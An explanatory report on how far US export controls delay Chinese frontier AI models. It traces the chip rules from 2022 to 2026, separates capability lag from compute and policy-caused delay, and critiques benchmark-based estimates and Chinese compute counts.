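# How long export controls delay foreign frontier AI models, and whether efficiency shocks change the answer

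## What the controls restrict and what "delay" means

An export control requires exporters to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the rules for products with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has applied them to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make such chips, chiefly to keep both out of China. BIS cites military advantage as its reason. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary of the December 2024 rules by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing the growth of a Chinese semiconductor industry.

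Success at that kind of aim is naturally measured in months. Estimates differ partly because people use "delay" to mean several things, which may not be similar in size.

### Where the compute goes

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that applies them to an input. During training, chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, and the program adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Running the finished model on a user's request is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications and additions that many chips can do in parallel, and "compute" is the capacity to do them. Because data centres hold chips of different makes and ages, analysts measure their combined compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (introduced in 2022) that would supply the same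 amount.

Developers need compute long before the training run that produces the model they release. They test designs, data mixtures and training methods on smaller models. Most of these trials yield nothing useful, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them in a month. Outsiders tend to miss this stage because companies seldom report it. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, quotes the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who objects to measuring a model's cost by its final pretraining run because that leaves out the earlier experiments. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest phase of training.

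If nothing else changes, a final training run that needs 21.6 million chip-hours takes 90 days on 10,000 chips and 180 days on 5,000. Inference then uses compute for as long as anyone uses the model, and each answer takes more compute when the model reasons at length before replying. Inference is also now part of training, because developers have a model produce many attempts at a task and train it further on the successful ones.

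A shortage of chips may therefore mean fewer experiments, a smaller or slower training run, or fewer customers served, and only some of these immediately affect the quality of the best model. Chips also differ in how well they suit each stage. In November 2026, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, described Chinese companies that already ran their models on chips from Huawei and other domestic makers but had until recently preferred Nvidia's for training. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, told the agency that the restrictions had barely affected companies that build AI into their applications, because very few of them train their own models.

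### What the rules cover

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100's TPP is about 15,800. Exporters need a licence for chips above certain TPP values, and the agency's usual policy for China has been a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal.

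The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Processors sit idle while they wait for data, and memory speed often limits how fast inference runs, so a country that cannot get HBM will struggle to build competitive AI chips even if it can make the processors.

Controls on chip-making equipment act more slowly than controls on finished chips. They lower the number and quality of chips that Chinese factories can make in later years, but don't reduce the supply to Chinese laboratories this year. Without them, a ban on finished chips would matter only until domestic production caught up. CSIS judges that the whole policy depends on stopping large-scale smuggling and on stopping Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a workable substitute for Nvidia's chips. It expects the controls, at best, to slow Chinese efforts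 to do either.

Chinese companies can also rent time on chips in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia, without any chip entering China. For years BIS advised that a firm supplying computing capacity fell outside its regulations because it shipped no commodity, software or technology to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies used this route. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, some of it for Chinese clients. Counting only the chips inside China therefore understates the compute that Chinese developers can use.

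### The rules since 2022

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the American effort to tighten semiconductor controls on China to 2018, but the rules that matter for AI began on 7 October 2022. At first, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both a processing rate equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 and an interconnect speed (the rate at which chips pass data to each other) of 600 gigabytes a second. According to CSIS, whose account rests partly on interviews with government and industry sources, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design a product that exceeded only one threshold. But Nvidia could slow the interconnect on finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses, without reducing their processing power, and it sold the result as the A800. The H800, a similar variant of the H100, took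 only minor re-engineering.

Former members of the government told CSIS that officials understood the problem by December 2022, but they did not correct the rule until 17 October 2023. Between those dates, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including some products of little use for AI. The chips already sold kept working after the rule changed. Because a control on sales limits what a country adds to its stock of chips, it takes time to affect the stock itself. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose models startled investors in January 2025, reported training on H800s.

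The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough for a chip to be restricted. Below that threshold, BIS looked at "performance density", TPP divided by chip area, so that a maker could not avoid the controls by selling many small chips instead of one large one. The licence requirements now extended to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, to curb shipments through third countries. A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on chip-making equipment. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368.

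In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Foreign direct product rules apply American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. They are essential for controlling HBM because two of its three main suppliers are South Korean.

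The outgoing Biden administration then tried to control chips almost everywhere. Its "diffusion rule" of 13 January 2025 sorted the world into three groups. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes these as close partners with practically free access, arms-embargoed countries with no access, and a middle tier with national quotas that included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before that date the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal withdrawal did not come until November 2026.

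In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators had begun to resist the sales, summoning Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the chip.

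In a larger concession, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20. The rule, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions on volume, testing and end users.

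Few of the H200s reached mainland China. Tang and Tran describe reports that Chinese regulators let some buyers import foreign chips only if they also bought domestic ones. In August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each (Goel, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*). Each company's American licence allowed it up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. On 16 November 2026, BIS filed the rule on rented compute, which took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data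 centre anywhere that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

The rules have changed so many times, sometimes becoming looser, that "the effect of the controls" has no single meaning. Anyone estimating it has to specify which rules they are comparing with which alternative, and over what dates. They also have to account for the Chinese government's own restrictions. If Chinese regulators turn away a chip that American law permits, its absence from China's stock is not an effect of the American controls.

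### Three quantities under one name

Three quantities go by the name of delay. The capability lag is the time between the leader reaching some level of measured ability and the follower reaching it. In symbols, if the leader first reaches level *c* at date *L(c)* and the follower at date *F(c)*, the lag at that level is *F(c) − L(c)*. The compute delay concerns chips, and is how much later a country's stock of compute reaches a given size because of a rule. The policy-caused delay is the part of the capability lag that would vanish had there been no export controls, or

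policy-caused delay = actual lag − lag without controls.

A hypothetical example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the leader's best model first scores 150 on a test on 1 January 2030, and the follower's best model does so on 1 August. The rest of the dates are in the table.

| Quantity | Earlier date | Later date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | 1 January 2030: the leader scores 150 | 1 August 2030: the follower scores 150 | 7 |
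| Compute delay | 1 March 2030: the follower would have had 500,000 H100-equivalents without the controls | 1 March 2031: the follower has them | 12 |
| Policy-caused delay | 1 May 2030: the follower would have scored 150 without the controls | 1 August 2030: the follower scores 150 | 3 |

The figures in the table are consistent. Chips that arrive twelve months late may delay the model by less than twelve months, because the follower can use a larger share of its chips for one training run, adopt methods the leader has published, or train on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). Four of the seven months would have existed without the controls, perhaps because the follower started later or had less money or fewer experienced researchers.

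In this example, attributing all seven observed months to the controls gives more than double their actual effect, and quoting the twelve months gives four times that effect. A short lag doesn't prove that the controls do nothing either, because the lag might have been even shorter without them.

The three measures also differ in how much of each anyone can observe. Test scores and release dates show the capability lag more or less directly. The compute delay depends on one hypothetical date, when the stock would have reached the same size without the rule. The policy-caused delay requires a full account of what would have happened without controls, including, strictly speaking, what would have happened to the leader. The table assumes that the leader scores 150 on 1 January with or without controls. But chips that Nvidia may not sell in China can go to American buyers. If those buyers would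 otherwise have had fewer chips, the leader would have reached 150 later without controls, and the controls account for more than three months of the lag. This is plausible enough that the Federal Register text on the H200 requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not displace American orders.

### Looking back and looking forward

The capability lag can itself be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, which is a matter of record. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

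The backward and forward lags are equal only if the follower will advance as fast as the leader has. If the leader has been gaining one point a month on the test and the follower is seven points behind, the backward lag is 7 ÷ 1 = 7 months. The forward lag, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present score, is also seven months if the follower gains one point a month. It is ten months if the follower gains 0.7 points a month, perhaps because chips have become scarcer, and five months if it gains 1.4. In general, if the gap is *G* points, the leader has gained *r* points a month and the follower will gain *s*, both at steady rates, then the backward lag is *G/r* months and the forward lag is *G/s*.

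This matters because a new rule changes only the rate of future progress. The Straits Times report describes Chinese laboratories as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals, but it also quotes a Shanghai investor, Bob Chen, calling the latest restrictions a "total lockdown" in the short term. Both may be right, since models already released reflect chips that their makers obtained earlier, and Chen is talking about future models. Which reading a policymaker should care about depends on the purpose of the controls, which Tang and Tran find is still ambiguous: it might be to cap Chinese capability, to slow its growth, or only to shape the conditions under which it develops. A successful cap would make the forward lag permanent, while slower growth would lengthen it.

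### Why China, and in what order to estimate

The controls target many countries besides China. The list of arms-embargoed destinations in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also includes Belarus, Iran and North Korea. Of the countries listed, only China has companies whose models come near the frontier, meaning the most capable general models in existence at a given date, so only China's lag is short enough to measure in months. These companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. China also has its own chip industry, which makes the equipment controls worth studying, and the American rules on AI chips name China in their stated purpose. Countries in the middle tier of the diffusion rule might have served as a comparison, but the government never enforced the quotas.

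For China, an estimate of the delay starts with the capability lag because it has the best evidence and usually sets an upper limit. Unless Chinese developers would have led without the controls, the controls cannot have caused more than the full lag. The next step is to count the compute that Chinese developers can use, including rented, smuggled and domestically made chips, and compare it with what American developers have. Converting the resulting ratio, say one to five, into months requires assumptions about how fast stocks of compute grow and how much compute a given gain in ability takes. The result is often longer than the lag measured by test scores, and that discrepancy needs explaining.

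One can estimate how much of the lag is due to policy only after these steps, by working out what Chinese companies would have bought and built without the controls. The same reasoning can be used to predict the effect of a change in the rules. An efficiency shock is a sudden and widely noticed fall in the compute or money needed to reach a given capability. It comes last because it changes the relationship between compute and capability that the earlier steps rely on, and because one needs the estimate from before the shock to see whether the answer has changed.

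## Measuring how far behind the best Chinese models are

The capability lag is the difference between two dates, so measuring it requires a scale of ability and a record of when each country's models reached each point on it. No single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) works as a scale for long. The best models now solve nearly everything in the tests of 2023, and a test hard enough to separate today's best models would have given the models of 2023 scores near zero. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It publishes the scores with release dates, so anyone can use them to check other claims about China's lag.

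### From test results to one score

The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a single ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. A model's expected share of the marks is then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On a benchmark with difficulty *D* = 150 and slope *a* = 0.2, a model with an ability *C* of 145 would score 27 per cent, one at 155 73 per cent and one at 160 88 per cent. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the recorded scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on the same scale, provided that enough other models' scores link their tests.

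The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Differences in points are therefore meaningful, but percentage differences aren't. In July 2026 the best Chinese model scored 157.3 and the best American one 162.5. The American frontier had passed 157.3 more than four months earlier, so describing the Chinese model as 3 per cent behind would understate the gap.

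Percentages from single benchmarks mislead in a similar way. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, with an Anthropic model that scored 83.4. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how long American models took to get from 81.1 to 83.4.

### From scores to months

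Epoch AI calculates a lag for each day and reports the average as its headline figure. For each day, it takes the highest score any Chinese model had reached by then and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between those two days. Epoch leaves out the earliest model from each country because probably neither was at the true frontier.

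By this method, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The longest gap ran from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it.

The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025, so the average covers 2023 to 2025. Applying the same rule to the scores Epoch published in September 2026 gives an average of 6.0 months for January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 7.7. That is slightly shorter than the long-run average, though it is based on only eight months of data.

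The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases a model better than the previous Chinese best, and then it drops overnight. On 15 July 2026 it was 7.1 months, and the next day, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, it fell to 4.4. Chinese laboratories set a new national best on six days between January and August, and the lag on those days averaged 4.9 months, over a month less than the average for the whole period. Journalists usually ask how far behind China is on the day of a big release, so their figures tend to be low.

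### Open-weight is not the same as Chinese

Many published figures compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and found a lag of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because the unrounded earlier figure was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch averaged it over levels of ability instead of over days.

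These figures measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, though people often quote them as China's lag. The two lags are similar at present because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. They differed in the summer of 2024, when the best open-weight model was Llama 3.1-405B, made by the American company Meta. Epoch rated it level with the best closed model, so the open-weight lag was zero, while the best Chinese model scored more than three points lower.

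The best Chinese model may also not be open-weight. In mid-June 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6. Alibaba had kept earlier models in that series closed. The highest-scoring open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, at 152.0.

### Why the same gap can be four, six or seven months

The open-weight study for 2026 shows how much the answer depends on the method. The average gap in score was 8 points. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate the gap is worth

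8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months.

Yet Epoch's headline figure is four months. It rises to six if the open-weight model must outscore the closed model it is catching up with.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats uncertainty. A model's score depends on which benchmarks people happened to run on it. To see how much this matters, Epoch uses bootstrapping, which means it repeatedly draws a random set of results from the real set, allowing repeats, and refits the index each time. If the open-weight model beats an earlier frontier model in at least 5 per cent of the draws, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up with that model. With 500 draws, the number Epoch used to estimate the frontier's rate of progress, 25 wins would be enough.

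As an example, the table shows how far behind GLM-5.2 was on 16 June 2026, its release date in Epoch's data. The lag depends on which American models we count as tied with it.

| What counts as drawing level | First American model still ahead | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 must score at least as high | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 210 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 1.04 points higher, is a tie | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 187 |
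| GPT-5.2 Pro, 3.05 points higher, is a tie too | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 131 |

Estimates of the lag run from a little over four months to almost seven. Under the one-point rule that Epoch uses to compare countries, GLM-5.2 misses a tie with Gemini 3 Pro by 0.04 points, which changes the estimated lag by 23 days. Dividing the gap in points by the long-run rate of improvement gives a longer lag. GLM-5.2 was 10.5 points below Claude Fable 5, then the best American model, which is nine months at 14 points a year. That overstates the lag, because the American frontier had been rising faster than that since November.

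The 5 per cent rule is a reasonable way to avoid claiming a lead that the data can't support, but it shortens the estimated lag whenever the data are poor. If Epoch had so few benchmark results that no difference between models was significant, the rule would give a lag of zero. More testing could then lengthen the estimate without any change in the models. So four months is best read as the time for which closed models have been clearly ahead. Six months is the better central estimate, and it agrees with the result for Chinese models over nearly the same period.

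### Tests of cyber skills

Several of the checks on Epoch's figures concern hacking, an ability governments particularly care about. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months. AISI tested only cyber tasks and warned against generalising from them, but NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the result as a finding about AI models in general.

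Epoch has a separate index for cyber benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on this index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article, cites Epoch for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model and the number of months match Barry's cyber result, so the article is probably describing the cyber gap in broader terms.

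The article's headline gives a longer lag of "up to nine months", but this is a forecast. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind, and the article supposes that this could grow to nine if American companies manage to curb distillation. Most of the predicted increase would come from American companies guarding their models' outputs, with or without export controls.

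### The American government's estimate

Soon after DeepSeek V4 Pro was released in April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested it on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models, close to GPT-5, and concluded that the gap between the countries was widening. DeepSeek had claimed a gap of three to six months in its own technical report, according to the newsletter *A week of new models*.

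The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, shows a roughly constant gap. CAISI is part of the department that administers the export controls. But Epoch's data support CAISI's assessment of this one model's capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

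CAISI's broader conclusions are less certain. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model so far, but Epoch's index puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, nearly two points higher. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so Epoch's order could be wrong. If it is right, the best Chinese model that week was about five months behind, and the eight-month gap applies to DeepSeek rather than to China as a whole.

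CAISI's claim in May that the gap was widening was accurate for the preceding months but out of date by the summer. The gap between the best American and best Chinese scores grew from 8.6 points at the start of 2026 to 10.7 at the end of April, its widest of the year as of August, and had fallen to 5.2 by mid-July.

### Public and private tests

Anyone, including people who train models, can read the questions in a public benchmark, while the owners of a private benchmark keep its questions secret. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the two kinds. He set a series of score thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks and measured the time between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. DeepSeek's R1, for example, reached several thresholds in January 2025 that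 OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier.

Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Ihle found Chinese models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. He told the newspaper that Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. A laboratory can do this by failing to remove published questions from its training data, or by practising on similar tasks.

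Part of the difference may also come from how the models are hosted. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company's servers, so they often run the open-weight model on a third company's machines, where a faulty installation can lower the score. Nobody has measured how much this matters, but the faults would have to be large and common to explain a four-month difference.

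The private tests that include Chinese models point in the same direction as Ihle's average. METR, an American non-profit, rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, at just under an hour, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. METR has tested few Chinese models, so this one result doesn't establish a trend.

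Combining scores from different testers can distort the gap between two models. In CAISI's tests on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, some of them kept secret, DeepSeek V4 Pro reportedly solved 46 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63 per cent, a gap of 17 percentage points. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had scored Opus 4.6 at about 69 per cent. Comparing CAISI's figure for DeepSeek with the foundation's figure for Opus would widen the gap to about 23 points, because the two testers ran the models differently.

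### Is the catch-up time halving?

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, argues that open-weight models are catching up quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic (models that carry out long tasks with tools). It uses benchmarks suited to each era to measure how long open-weight models took to match that era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era.

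Their approach makes sense, since the tests that people cared about in 2023 are of little use for judging the models of 2026. But a trend across three eras consists of only two changes, and the researchers chose the eras, models and benchmarks themselves.

The result also does not hold on Epoch's index, where the original R1 passed o1-preview in January 2025, after 4.3 months rather than 8.5. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months on both measures. On those figures, the catch-up time has hardly changed. Ihle's analysis instead finds that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared and grew afterwards, but he finished it before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out.

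Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their scores. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet they prefer Fable for their daily work. They also measure how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of an era, which is different from the lag at a given date. By the time an open-weight model catches up, the closed laboratories usually have better models.

### Which way the errors run

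Training models to do well on public benchmarks makes the measured lag too short, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own estimate may be low. The ECI draws on many public tests, so it shares much of this bias. Ihle's comparison suggests that the lag on unfamiliar tasks could be up to four months longer than measured.

Every estimate so far dates a model from its release, but a laboratory can use a model for its own research, or give a government access to it, long before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly forty partners on 7 April 2026, but didn't release Fable 5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the same model, to the public until 9 June. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, dating the frontier from April instead of June would add two months to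 the lag of any follower that reaches that level.

Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, and equal delays on both sides would cancel out. The evidence is much better for American delays than for Chinese ones, so the size of the net error is unknown, but the public lag is probably shorter than the true lag. *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, a 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. That estimate is based only on public release dates and excludes Mythos-class models.

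Gaps in testing can make the measured lag too long. A model gets an ECI score only after enough people have tested it, and in October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the open-weight gap looked larger than it was because several new models had no scores yet. Noise in the scores can also lengthen the measured lag. The frontier is the highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Testers usually run more American models than Chinese ones, which gives the American side more chances of a lucky result.

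Revising an index can widen or narrow the measured gap. In Epoch's October 2025 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 134.8 and OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2. In the September 2026 data, they scored 140.6 and 147.1. The gap shrank from 9.3 points to 6.5, or from eight months to under six at 14 points a year. Neither model had changed, but Epoch had added test results and refitted the index. Comparing a Chinese score from one edition with an American score from the other can therefore give a very misleading gap.

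Finally, the result depends on only a few models. Six releases set the whole Chinese side of the comparison between January and August 2026, and one of them cut the lag by almost three months. If Moonshot had released Kimi K3 six weeks later, the lag on 30 July would have been 7.6 months instead of 4.8. But the average lag for the whole period would have been less than a week longer, because DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong models over the next three days. A difference of two or three months between readings taken a few weeks apart may therefore reflect only the timing of releases.

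Overall, the errors that shorten the estimated lag look larger than those that lengthen it. Six months is a fair estimate for publicly released models in 2026 on Epoch's mix of tests. Eight to ten months is more plausible for tasks that developers have not practised for, although that range comes from fewer tests and predates the summer's releases. Claims of three or four months mostly come from release days, generous rules about ties, or the developers themselves.

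### A checklist for claims of "X months behind"

- Find out who the follower is: one laboratory, the best open-weight model from anywhere, or the best Chinese model.
- See what the tests covered. A result for hacking or coding is not a result for general ability, and headlines often drop the qualification.
- Check whether the questions were public. If they were, the lag on new tasks is probably longer.
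- Separate measurements from forecasts. "Could fall nine months behind" and "is nine months behind" need different evidence.
- Ask whether the figure is for the day of a new release or an average over time. In 2026 the release-day figure was about a month lower.
- Look for the rule on ties. A follower that only has to be "not significantly worse" will seem closer than one that has to match the leader's score.
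- Look at which date the author used for the leading model. The end of training, a limited release to partners and a public release can be months apart.
- Make sure that both scores come from the same tester and the same edition of the index.
- If the gap is in points or per cent, find the dates on which the leader passed the follower's score. Dividing by an average rate of progress is a rougher substitute.
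- Note when the data end. One strong release can make a six-week-old figure wrong by months.

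## Counting the compute that Chinese developers can use

No company or government publishes a full count of the AI chips that Chinese developers can use. Analysts estimate the total from company accounts, estimates of factory output, court cases and records of foreign data centres. One widely quoted total comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to the technology site ServerNews, IFP estimated in October 2026 that China had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and would have 8.8 million in 2027. IFP counted legal imports, chips made in China, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chips designed in the United States would make up about 65 per cent of the 2027 total.

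Adding up the same four sources from other people's figures gives a similar total for 2026, with a wide margin of error.

### Converting chips to one unit

The usual way to convert a chip to H100-equivalents, set out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, is to divide its rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Dividing the chip's TPP, as defined in the export rules, by 15,832 gives the same answer. That is the TPP of the H200, according to the South China Morning Post, and the H200 does as many operations per second as the H100. Most of the values below use specifications collected in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

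| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 6,016 | 0.38 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 0.76 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.27 |
| Nvidia B300 | 40,000 | 2.53 |

The unit measures only a chip's arithmetic performance and ignores memory and everything else. By this count one Ascend 910C equals five H20s, yet ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates it slightly worse than a single H20 for training. Blablová and Rahman cite DeepSeek tests that put the 910C at about 60 per cent of an H100, rather than the 76 per cent this unit gives.

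Mistakes about number formats can also double a total. ChinaTalk says the B200 performs roughly 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would make it equal to five H100s instead of 2.3. That looks like Nvidia's figure for the special case where half the numbers are zeros and the chip skips them.

Official Chinese totals have the same problem. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) gives the industry ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations a second. That equals 1.9 million H100-equivalents if the ministry means 16-bit operations, and half as many if it means 8-bit. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that an earlier official figure, 788 exaflops in June 2025, was stated in 16-bit operations. That converts to 0.8 million H100-equivalents.

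### Legal imports

According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. The H800 has the same processing power as the H100, so the deliveries could be equal to anywhere from 150,000 H100s, if all were H20s, to a million, if all were H800s. The H800 had needed an export licence since October 2023, which makes the lower end more likely.

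The H200 has added little to this compute so far. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that the American commerce secretary confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling it in China. By July Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases, and analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". The August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came to about 20,000 H100-equivalents. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would raise IFP's total by 13 per cent, but they should be counted only once Chinese developers can use them.

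Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to use for AI. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes them as falling just under the export limits. If none exceeds a TPP of 4,800, each is worth at most 0.3 H100s, so a million are worth at most 300,000 H100s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, they are mainly useful for simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before the model starts to answer.

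### Chips made in China

A chip factory prints many processors on each silicon wafer, and its yield is the share that work. Blablová and Rahman reported yields below 50 per cent at SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC on a comparable process. At a yield of 45 per cent, SMIC needs twice as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number of working processors. The controls on chip-making equipment cause much of this gap, because worse machines produce more defects.

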